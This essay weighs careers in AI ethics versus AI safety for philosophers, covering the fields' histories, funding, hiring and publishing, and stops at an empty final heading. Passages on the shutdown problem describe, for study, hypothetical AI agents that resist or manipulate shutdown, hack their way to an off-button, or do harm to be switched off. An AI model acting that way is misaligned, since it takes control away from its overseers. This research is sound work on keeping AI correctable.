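# Choosing between AI ethics and AI safety as a career for philosophers

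## What AI ethics and AI safety mean as fields of work

AI ethics studies the moral and social questions raised by artificial intelligence, focusing on fairness, accountability and present harms. AI safety tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and has historically focused mostly on the risks of people losing control of AI systems and of human extinction. Universities, nonprofits, governments and AI companies employ philosophers and social scientists in both fields, and some job advertisements name the two together. But the fields grew out of different literatures, their researchers meet at different conferences, and since 2023 the two groups have argued in public.

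### What each field studies, and where

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the vocabulary of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. Injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers, as did the complaint that people often have no way to challenge an automated decision. Catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model, appeared almost entirely in the safety papers. The fields also use different methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, while many safety researchers examine the inner workings of models to see how they compute their answers. An AI model that scored the papers classified 95.4% of them as not seriously engaging with the other field. When the researchers checked a subset by hand, they at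 first agreed with the model only moderately, so the figure is imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that imprecision.

AI safety and AI ethics differ partly because of their origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what a machine much more intelligent than people would do, and then to a 2016 paper that recast this concern as technical problems. It traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect that someone gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to suspect that it has absorbed an existing inequality and spread it further.

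AI ethics is based in universities, in departments such as philosophy, law and computer science, and in research and advocacy groups such as the AI Now Institute in New York. Its two main conferences are FAccT and AIES. AI safety developed largely in nonprofits and company laboratories. It has no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to it, and its researchers share much of their work as preprints (papers made public before, or without, peer review). Critics call the field insular. Some people work in both academia and industry. Kasirzadeh, for example, lists affiliations with the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University and with Google DeepMind.

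A university career in philosophy starts with a PhD, which takes three or four years in Britain and often six or more in the United States. Many graduates then take one or more postdocs, which are fixed-term research jobs of perhaps one to three years each. The goal is usually a tenure-track post, in which a philosopher teaches and publishes for around six years before the university reviews their record and either makes the job permanent or ends it. British universities don't use the tenure system and instead hire lecturers on probation. Each job advertisement specifies an area of specialisation (AOS), the research field in which the department wants the new hire to publish. Nonprofits and companies hire outside this system and seldom offer anything like tenure.

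### Existential risk and effective altruism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term broadly to include a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can undo. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people arguing about AI mostly use the term to mean extinction. The paper describes two routes to extinction. In one, somebody uses AI to build, say, a new pathogen. In the other, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and people cannot stop it.

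Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, usually by comparing causes on evidence and expected results. Many of its members came to rank existential risk among the most important causes, and its donors fund much of AI safety. Some members also accept longtermism, the view that people should give very heavy weight to how their present choices affect the far future. One can worry about AI catastrophe without accepting longtermism. The research agenda in the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* describes the institute's AI work as complementing longtermism but not relying on it.

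### The quarrel over present and future harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. The letter cited a well-known critique of language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected to the letter, calling the harms of AI "real and present" and blaming them on the people and corporations who deploy it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the critique, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Two months later more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI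 with pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. By the end of the year, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) had described an "identity-based conflict" between the two groups.

Critics on the ethics side charge that talk of extinction from AI distracts from its present harms. A June 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which benefits technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues restate the charge as a formal argument and dispute its causal premise. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. Even if such talk did bring in money, they add, some of it could go to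 work on present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which stayed higher than their concern about catastrophe throughout. In one study, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the largest study did not reproduce this result.

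This is a good reply to the claim about public opinion, but it does not address the claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly notes that funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain open questions. Someone choosing a career has more reason to care about these than about survey respondents' opinions.

People on the safety side reply that present harms, though real, are the smaller problem. They compare problems by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. A policy that cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million of the roughly eight billion people now alive, without counting future generations. Few remedies for biased software could do as much good by this measure. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, reject this calculation. They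 argue that its probabilities are only experts' opinions, and that human rights are not quantities that a larger number can outweigh. A defender can answer that the risk exists whether or not anyone estimates it.

The reply that seems hardest to dismiss accepts the arithmetic but disputes its inputs. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which AI systems well short of human ability could already worsen existential risks from other sources. Loi and colleagues describe one such path, in which rights violations erode democracy and an eroded democracy cannot coordinate against a threat to its survival. If that is even roughly right, some work on present harms counts as work on extinction risk. Two safety researchers, Brauner and Chan, made a similar case in TIME in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Nobody has measured how much such work reduces the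 larger risk.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think part of the trouble lies in how people use the word "safety". They start from a definition they call the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that the field's habits contradict this definition, even though many safety researchers would accept it.

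Some definitions of AI safety focus on catastrophe. The Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, cites the danger that misaligned AI may pose to civilisation as its reason for existing, and an influential technical agenda stresses "long-term and long-tail risks". Other definitions treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that finds and reduces hazards in engineered systems. This second definition would exclude much of what philosophers do, including conceptual work on value alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on appropriate goals or values.

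They oppose both habits and ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They want one that explains why the field's central projects belong together and helps reduce harm. Their case on explanation is strong. Most technical safety research runs experiments on today's models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of what its training text contained, and a definition that separates the two obscures their shared cause.

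Their argument about reducing harm is weaker. They imagine three research communities and conclude that the one built on the Safety Conception would do best, but they also stipulate that this community ranks every project by how much harm it is expected to prevent. Any community that ranked projects this way would do well. Whether a wider label would lead real funders to do so is an empirical question.

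On Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view, a researcher who finds that a lending model wrongly refuses Black applicants, and tries to make this happen less often, is doing AI safety. They conclude that such work belongs in the same venues as work on catastrophe, that laboratories should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should be open to proposals that never mention existential risk. They do not say catastrophe matters less by definition, but they think its priority has to be justified case by case, and they suspect it could not always be. Questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people already harmed, still fall largely outside AI safety.

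In traditional safety science, "safe" meant free of unacceptable risk to health, property and the environment (Fearnley and Habli 2025, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*). By that standard, systemic injustice and existential risk are both new additions, so neither side can claim the word as its own. Fearnley and Habli grant that a wider concept helps people see how risks interact, but it can also become too broad to guide anyone. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that one summit declaration had put under safety "pretty much all values under the sun".

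### Four test cases

An auditor might check a hiring tool for bias by feeding it pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This is textbook AI ethics. It also counts as AI safety on the simple definition, because the auditor wants fewer people wrongly turned away, but not on the catastrophic definition. A philosopher on the project might instead ask whether any measurement can capture fairness. That question may fall outside safety even on the simple definition, because safety researchers usually assume they already know what counts as harm.

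Designing an agent that accepts being shut down is as central to AI safety as auditing is to AI ethics. Swoboda and colleagues explain that this is difficult because a system cannot achieve its goal, whatever that is, once someone has switched it off, so a capable system has a reason to resist. Yet its developers will most want to switch it off when they have specified its goal badly. Designing an agent whose preferences give it no reason to resist is partly a problem in decision theory, so it suits some philosophers well. AI ethics has more to offer on the question of who should have the power to shut a system down.

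Testing a language model's moral competence, meaning whether it judges moral questions well and for good reasons, belongs to both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two overlap most directly in value alignment. Of the 59 papers in their collection that substantively combined the fields, 31% dealt with normative and moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that ignored the other field. Whether a test is closer to ethics or safety depends on its purpose. A company that wants to catch harmful advice before release is doing safety evaluation, while a philosopher who wants to know whether the model understands moral reasons at all may not be trying to prevent any harm.

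The hardest question to assign to either field is whether an AI system can itself be harmed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take seriously the possibility that some digital minds will be sentient or have moral status on other grounds. Both fields mostly study harm to people. Read literally, the Safety Conception covers any harm that comes from developing AI, so it would include protecting a sentient system from a painful training process. Whether the system can feel pain is a question that comes before harm reduction and belongs to the philosophy of mind and moral theory. A philosopher could work on it within either field or outside both.

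### Who works with whom

The two fields share problems, but their researchers have not yet done much work together, at least in computer science. In a December 2025 study, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, mostly on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, first by keyword and then with a language model. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, excluded those with only one paper, and mapped co-authorship among the remaining 4,564.

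Of the collaborations in this network, 83.1% stayed within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, presumably because the calculations treat mixed authors differently. Yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, which suggests that the two fields are not completely separate.

Roytburg and Miller also report that the links between the fields depend on very few people, but nearly all of this concentration comes from the ordinary fact that a few researchers write with many others. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths from a safety author to an ethics author, and they still lay on 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. (The abstract gives this as 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.) Their better evidence of separation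 is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels.

The sample leaves out journals and preprints. AI safety relies on preprints, but the omission of journals matters more for philosophers, because one who had written for both fields in journals like *Philosophical Studies*, where Harding and Kirk-Giannini published their article, would not appear in the network.

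## Where the jobs and the money are, and how long they last

People who compare careers in AI ethics and AI safety often call one more stable, which can mean at least three things: that its contracts are longer, that its employers are more likely to keep a post going when the contract or grant runs out, or that it has lower funder concentration, meaning its jobs depend less on a few donors. A job can be stable in one of these senses but not in another. A nonprofit researcher on a three-year contract may be almost sure of renewal as long as one foundation stays interested, and almost sure to lose the job if it doesn't. A postdoc at a large public university may depend on no single donor and still have to leave after two years.

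### Universities

Philosophy departments seek specialists in AI far more often than they did a decade ago. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, searched for AI and related terms, such as "machine learning" and "robotics", in advertisements on PhilJobs, the main listing of academic philosophy jobs in the English-speaking world. The share of advertisements that listed AI among the desired specialisations rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025.

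Lassiter searched with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated its errors from samples. About 11% of the advertisements in the AI group probably did not belong there (95% confidence interval 6–19%), and most of these mistakes were in the earlier years. The search also missed perhaps 100 to 280 real AI jobs over the whole period. Because the two errors partly cancel, Lassiter puts the uncertainty for any one year at 10–15%. If that is a relative error, the true share for 2025 is between about 14% and 18%, which is still consistent with the long rise. But the missed advertisements mostly used phrases such as "algorithmic fairness" and "trustworthy AI", so the search probably undercounted AI ethics in particular.

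Since 2015, more than half of the AI jobs have been junior posts, in which Lassiter includes tenure-track jobs, fixed-term jobs and postdocs. 2016 was the last full year in which the fixed-term share exceeded the tenure-track share. Lassiter concludes that departments see AI as a long-term investment. This seems right, since a department that expected interest in AI to pass could hire somebody for two years instead.

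Brian Leiter, who runs the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, predicted "a lot of weak appointments", because so few philosophers have expertise in the area. (His figure of more than 20% of advertisements appears to come from the incomplete data for 2026.) Meyvis (2026), in *AI and the job market for philosophers*, answered that nobody has long experience with generative AI, and that philosophers ought to do some of the work anyway. Meyvis's more important point for a job-seeker is that AI's share of advertisements rose between 2023 and 2025 because departments advertised fewer jobs overall, while the number of AI jobs did not grow.

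Suppose departments advertise 200 jobs one year, and 20 of them (10%) mention AI. Two years later they advertise 125 jobs, and again 20 mention AI. The share has risen to 16%, but AI specialists have no more jobs to apply for, and everyone else has 75 fewer. Lassiter describes the reverse after 2020, when the number of AI jobs held steady but their share fell because other hiring recovered from the pandemic.

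Competition for the AI jobs has probably also grown. In the comments on the Daily Nous version of Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market*, an anonymous adjunct advised colleagues to publish just enough on AI to list it as a specialisation, then return to their own interests once hired. Other readers attributed the demand for AI specialists to outside funding and to students who want courses on AI.

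The 16% includes jobs in both ethics and safety, and many that belong to neither field. In mid-October 2026 PhilJobs listed at least six posts whose area of specialisation named the ethics of AI. Only one of them, a tenure-track job asking for "AI Ethics or Safety", mentioned safety. At least as many posts asked more generally for the philosophy of AI, which could suit a specialist in machine consciousness as well as an ethicist. A philosopher who works on safety can apply for a good number of these jobs, but usually as a specialist in AI ethics or the philosophy of AI.

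A tenured post is the most secure contract in either field, and most universities have enough sources of income that no single donor could end the post. Philosophers are most at risk in the years before tenure, but even a permanent contract may end if the department closes. Times Higher Education's *The AI era is exactly the wrong time* argued against the threatened closure of the philosophy programme at the University of Dundee.

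Political science has also been advertising fewer jobs. The American Political Science Association's *eJobs Data* (2026) shows 503 advertisements between September 2025 and February 2026, down from 582 in the same months a year earlier. The tenure-track share barely moved, at 53%. Listings in political theory, the subfield closest to philosophy, fell. The figures don't show how many of the jobs involved AI.

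Public grants for AI ethics since 2025 are hard to trace. University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) mentions a new project, funded by the European Research Council, on the use of AI in science, a topic close to AI ethics. Private foundations have committed more. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, have pooled $500 million over five years in a coalition called Humanity AI. It announced its first $18 million in May 2026 (Cummings, 2026, *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet*).

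### Nonprofits and their donors

AI safety gets about ten times as much from a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Called Open Philanthropy until 2025, it mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

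The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, published by the grants platform Manifund, estimates how much eleven funders give. Coefficient gave about 70% of their total in 2025, whether one uses Coefficient's own figure or the bulletin's higher one of $400 million. If the estimates for 2026 hold, Coefficient's share will fall to a little over half, as Longview Philanthropy gives about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. These numbers are rough, and some money is counted twice because funders also give to each other.

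Having more donors helps less if their wealth rises and falls together. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, also hold much of their wealth in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient's chief executive expected AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

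Chen asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Another comment was that such a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may reassure donors, but people paid from their grants could still lose their salaries.

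Concentration of funding can also be hard to see from outside an organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters of a nonprofit that does safety research. Yet Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a single three-year grant of $28.7 million from Open Philanthropy in September 2025. If the $30 million includes this grant, as it appears to, one of the five supplied nearly all of the money. A job candidate could reasonably ask a nonprofit what share of its budget comes from its largest donor, and when that grant ends. Coefficient's large recent grants run for two or three years. It granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

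Little of this money is meant for philosophers. Coefficient's announcement includes $10 million to help found an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, but nothing similar for philosophy. The nearest precedent is a much smaller grant of $1,433,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the award to February 2023.

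The fellowship was generous but short, offering PhD students and postdocs $60,000, student fees and a housing stipend from January to August 2023 (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks 2022). In the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, a reader who was unsure about taking seven months away from a PhD asked whether the programme would run again, and the organisers would not promise that. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building Projects* now lists it among past projects.

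The organisation's own funding was no more certain. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant* (2023) records a payment of $1,866,559 that October, enough to run CAIS for about a year, after which it would have to find other donors. CAIS survived and has since offered an AI and Society Fellowship. According to Granted AI, a grant-listing site, the fellowship pays a $25,000 stipend and seeks researchers in political philosophy, economics, law and international relations.

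Other openings suit people who want to stay at a university. The fellowship programme FIG (2025) has taken philosophy postgraduates to work five to ten hours a week on subjects such as decision theory and AI sentience. PhilJobs lists a postdoc at the University of Toronto's Artificial Consciousness Initiative, open to applications until 8 January 2027. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, though there may be delays, according to the funder bulletin. Longview's Digital Minds Fund and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures fund work on AI welfare.

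Coefficient's own calls for proposals are not always open. The one on AI governance closed in January 2026, and Granted AI quotes Coefficient's decision to spend more staff time looking for gaps to fill itself. That favours people its grantmakers already know. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a further Coefficient call, worth $10–30 million and open until August, for research and policy work on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The largest funder of AI safety was therefore also funding work that many people would call AI ethics.

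Donor money has disappeared before. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed the FTX Future Fund, which became one of the largest donors to AI safety within months of its launch in early 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's bankruptcy estate later recovered money from some grant recipients.

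The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, closed in April 2024 for a different reason. According to the institute, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Donors could not keep it open because the decision was the university's. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, closed in 2025. Some researchers from the two institutes moved to companies and nonprofits. Adam Bales is now at Google DeepMind, and Patrick Butlin is at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing. A donor-funded university post can end if either the donor or the university withdraws support.

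### AI companies

Company jobs usually have no end date, but they don't offer tenure. Nobody seems to have good figures on how many philosophers companies employ. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) named four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind in March, and added a fifth at Anthropic in July. Its readers supplied others, at places including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The list is a minimum, but even if the two laboratories employed several times as many philosophers as it names, the number would be small compared with the 219 active listings on PhilJobs in October.

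Press coverage has made the route look wider. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2026 that the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers. The Economist quoted the philosopher Luciano Floridi describing departures from philosophy departments as a "haemorrhaging". Leiter called this obvious nonsense in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers*, on Leiter Reports, because there are still far more people with philosophy PhDs than jobs for them. In *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, published in July, Kagan, who has a philosophy PhD and has worked at Google and Meta, questioned whether AI has created a new career path for philosophers.

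The evidence on pay is poor. *Media Report on AI and Philosophy* (2026), on the philosopher Bin Song's website, describes a Washington Times article that played down reports of salaries up to $400,000. A few senior people may earn that much, but it would be unwise to plan on it. Press coverage can also mislead readers about who gets these jobs. A Daily Nous reader pointed out that a New York Times article called "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major" seemed to be about undergraduates, but everyone in it had graduate training.

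Some of the work is casual. One philosopher told Daily Nous about consulting for AI firms, which involved giving a model moral dilemmas, challenging the weak points in its argument and writing a report on its reasoning. Another reader, close to finishing a PhD in AI ethics and governance, had found that most company roles on offer required hands-on programming. "Working with an AI company" can therefore mean anything from a few hours of paid marking to a permanent research job, and a count that combines the two is little help in judging anyone's prospects.

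A company job also depends on one employer's priorities. If the employer hired philosophers partly for ethics-washing, meaning to improve its image without changing what it does, it may lose interest in them once it no longer needs to improve its image. Moving to a safety nonprofit offers limited protection, because a crash in AI valuations could leave a philosopher at Anthropic without a job, wipe out the value of any shares, and sharply reduce the donations that fund those nonprofits. A university post offers better protection, and a few people keep one. Harvey Lederman, who joined Anthropic in July, plans to continue teaching at New York University.

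### The time to tenure

The university route takes a long time, which matters more if AI is changing quickly. *Philosophy academia*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, gives a common timeline for a successful philosopher: five to seven years for the PhD, two to three in postdocs or other short-term jobs, and five to nine on the tenure track. The total is 12 to 19 years. Someone who starts a PhD in 2027 would finish it between 2032 and 2034, start a tenure-track job between 2034 and 2037, and get tenure between 2039 and 2046. Someone who finishes a PhD in 2027 would get tenure between 2034 and 2039.

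These dates are for people whose careers go well. The guide, written in 2015 and last substantially revised in 2019, put the chance of getting a permanent post at a research-focused university at close to 30% for graduates of the top programmes, and much lower for most others.

Coefficient writes that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within the next few years, and it has a team that plans for this. But it says it is uncertain, and thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer to arrive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects on the economy and society would unfold over decades, because people and organisations are slow to adopt even very capable tools.

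If Coefficient's faster scenario is right, our new PhD student may still be writing a thesis when the most important decisions about AI are made, and a two-year grant could cover most of the time left to influence them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a philosopher who gets tenure in 2046 will still have plenty to work on, long after today's grants have ended. Nobody has to wait for tenure to work on AI, though, which makes the choice less stark. The CAIS fellowship took PhD students, and graduate students publish.

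The order in which a philosopher takes jobs may matter more than the forecast. 80,000 Hours warns that philosophers who leave academia after a PhD find it very hard to return, because hiring committees look for recent publications and distrust a "stale" degree. A few years of other work before the PhD generally don't hurt an application. A short safety job therefore carries little risk for someone who hasn't started a PhD, even if its funding disappears. Someone who has just finished a PhD takes a bigger risk by leaving academia, and would do well to keep publishing in philosophy journals while the grant lasts.

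## Who counts as an expert, and how work gets published

Publishing journal articles keeps it possible to return to a university job, but many of the people a philosopher of AI has to convince will never read them. A researcher has legitimacy with a particular audience when its members take the researcher's work seriously enough to hire, fund, cite or believe them, so a philosopher can have a lot of legitimacy with one audience and none with another.

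### Four audiences

Philosophy hiring committees look mainly for articles in peer-reviewed philosophy journals. Few committee members specialise in AI, so most can't easily judge a technical paper and rely on the journal's reputation and on letters from philosophers they have heard of. A widely read blog post is unlikely to get a candidate an interview, though it may come up in one.

AI safety researchers care more about whether an idea helps with a problem they already recognise, and they often hear of it from someone they know. The journalist Celia Ford writes in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people who want to join the Alignment Forum must first win the trust of existing members, for instance with good posts on LessWrong, the larger and more open forum from which it grew. Working on alignment for a living isn't enough, and a professor with a dozen journal articles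 would still have to earn that trust.

AI companies publish little about how they choose philosophers. They presumably want people who can help with the behaviour of actual models, but reputation may matter too. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that WIRED's Joel Khalili suspects hiring philosophers lets a company show its models deserve the attention of "serious people". If so, a well-known academic is more useful to a company than an equally good but lesser-known philosopher.

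A university post still counts for a lot with the public. When an Irish Times columnist wondered in August 2026 whether philosophy could make AI ethical, he asked Oisín Keohane, a lecturer at the University of Dundee. Keohane answered that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it", according to the university's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026). But standing with newspapers doesn't protect a job, and Dundee's philosophy programme has been threatened with closure.

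### Four ways to publish

Committees differ, so the last column here is only a rough guide.

| Route | Who reviews | Usual wait | Credit from a philosophy hiring committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy journal | An editor, then usually two anonymous referees | Several months to more than a year | High |
| FAccT or AIES | Anonymous researchers on the conference's reviewing panel | About three months, with one deadline a year | Some, mostly for jobs in AI ethics |
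| Preprint | Moderators, who check that it looks like a research paper | Days | Little until a journal accepts it |
| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Readers, in public comments | Hours | Almost none |

A philosopher who submits to a journal first removes their name from the manuscript. The editor may reject it at once or send it to referees, who recommend rejection, revision or acceptance. Revision can take more than one round. A journal expects to be the only one considering a paper, so an author rejected after six months has to start again elsewhere. Journals normally publish an accepted paper online and assign it to a printed volume later. Löhr's *Editorial of the Inaugural Volume of “Philosophy of AI”* introduces a new journal for the subject that charges neither readers nor authors.

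Conferences work to a fixed calendar. FAccT, for example, usually takes submissions in January for a meeting in June. Reviewers score the papers, the organisers accept or reject them, and someone presents each accepted paper in person. A journal may refuse a paper that has appeared in full in a conference's proceedings, so philosophers who want a journal publication need to know whether the conference will publish the full text. FAccT has let authors publish only an abstract in its proceedings, which lets them submit the full paper to a journal.

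Preprints and forum posts skip this wait, and authors can combine them with either of the slower routes. Turning a forum post into a preprint can take less than an hour if the post already reads like a paper. Otherwise it may need substantial rewriting. Moderators at arXiv, the main preprint server in computer science, have rejected some converted posts.

### How the 2023 fellows published

The philosophers on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship used most of these routes. The Center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists eighteen papers by them, along with newspaper articles and radio interviews. Partway through the fellowship, they posted drafts on the Alignment Forum for comments, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. Several papers then went to journals that a hiring committee would recognise, including the British Journal for the Philosophy of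 Science and Inquiry.

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) is a good paper to follow. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Suppose it expects a 10% chance of a press if it does nothing and a 2% chance if it interferes, and interfering has no downside. It will interfere if it prefers staying on and its preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that prefers shutdown will try to get someone to press the button. The second theorem is that an agent that can rank outcomes finely enough to do useful work will, in many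 situations, prefer either staying on or shutting down. The third is that patient agents will accept losses now to control the button later. Anyone who wants to be sure an agent will leave the button alone must therefore choose at least one of the theorems' conditions for it to violate.

The Center dates the draft to 24 October 2023. Thornley posted a preprint on 7 March 2024 and a revised one on 9 April, the day after *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper. Acceptance came about five and a half months after the draft. The journal published the paper online on 19 June, about eight months after the draft, and put it in its 2025 volume. Other fellows waited longer. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) was accepted on 25 May 2024, almost exactly a year after the Center listed a draft. These are the successful cases, and a paper that two journals reject first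 could easily take two years.

Philosophers and forum readers wanted different things from Thornley's paper *The shutdown problem*. Under the LessWrong version, one commenter complained that the paper tried both to introduce newcomers to AI safety and to prove theorems, and that the second theorem was a well-known result made hard to follow by its presentation. Thornley replied that the main intended readers were academic philosophers and decision theorists, who tend to be comfortable with mathematics but new to AI safety. Thornley also said the slow detail had been useful, because work on the second and third theorems had first suggested a possible solution: giving agents incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. The commenter granted that the theorems had served their purpose if they had led to this idea.

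Peer review of the fellows' work was not entirely independent of their own circle. In June 2023 the Center advertised a special issue of Philosophical Studies on AI safety, edited by Cameron Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. Editors choose the referees. A hiring committee may not notice such a connection, but a sceptical reader of a fellow's paper might reasonably ask who edited it.

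### Was shutdown-seeking AI a new idea?

Two other philosophers, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), had approached the shutdown problem from the opposite direction. *Shutdown-seeking AI* proposes building AI systems whose only final goal is to shut down. People would keep shutdown out of reach and offer it in exchange for useful work. For example, they might lock the off-button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, so that a system that secretly learned to hack would use the skill to switch itself off.

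Goldstein and Robinson shared a draft on LessWrong in 2023, and a commenter soon wrote that the idea had been proposed before. Gwern, a prolific pseudonymous writer on AI, agreed, and said the draft's own citations showed it. Goldstein answered that the main earlier paper, by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, had considered such agents only briefly before dismissing them, and asked for other examples. Gwern had none to offer, and said this was "because it's not useful" to keep track of the idea.

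A philosopher at the Center who had written with Goldstein called this "an epistemic train wreck" and explained how academic referees handle the same suspicion. A referee who thinks a paper is derivative has to identify the specific earlier publication. If the referee can't, they drop the objection, because publishing the paper gives the field something to cite even if colleagues have already discussed the idea in private. Another forum user said he did remember the earlier discussions, but they were scattered across ten years of comment threads under different names.

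The academic rule seems better for deciding who gets credit, since a newcomer can't check a claim about comments nobody can find. But it doesn't test whether the idea is good, and some of the forum's criticism did. Gwern asked what "itself" would mean for a system that could copy or modify itself, and another reader pointed out that the quickest way for an AI to get people to switch it off might be to do something terrible. The journal version, accepted seven months after the draft, addresses versions of both objections, which the forum's readers had raised months earlier, in public and without pay. It credits an anonymous reviewer with the worry that a system might identify with all its copies and try to destroy the world to shut them all down. In reply to the worry about bad behaviour, it suggests a slow shutdown that would leave a misbehaving system too little computing power to continue.

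### The charge that AI safety is insular

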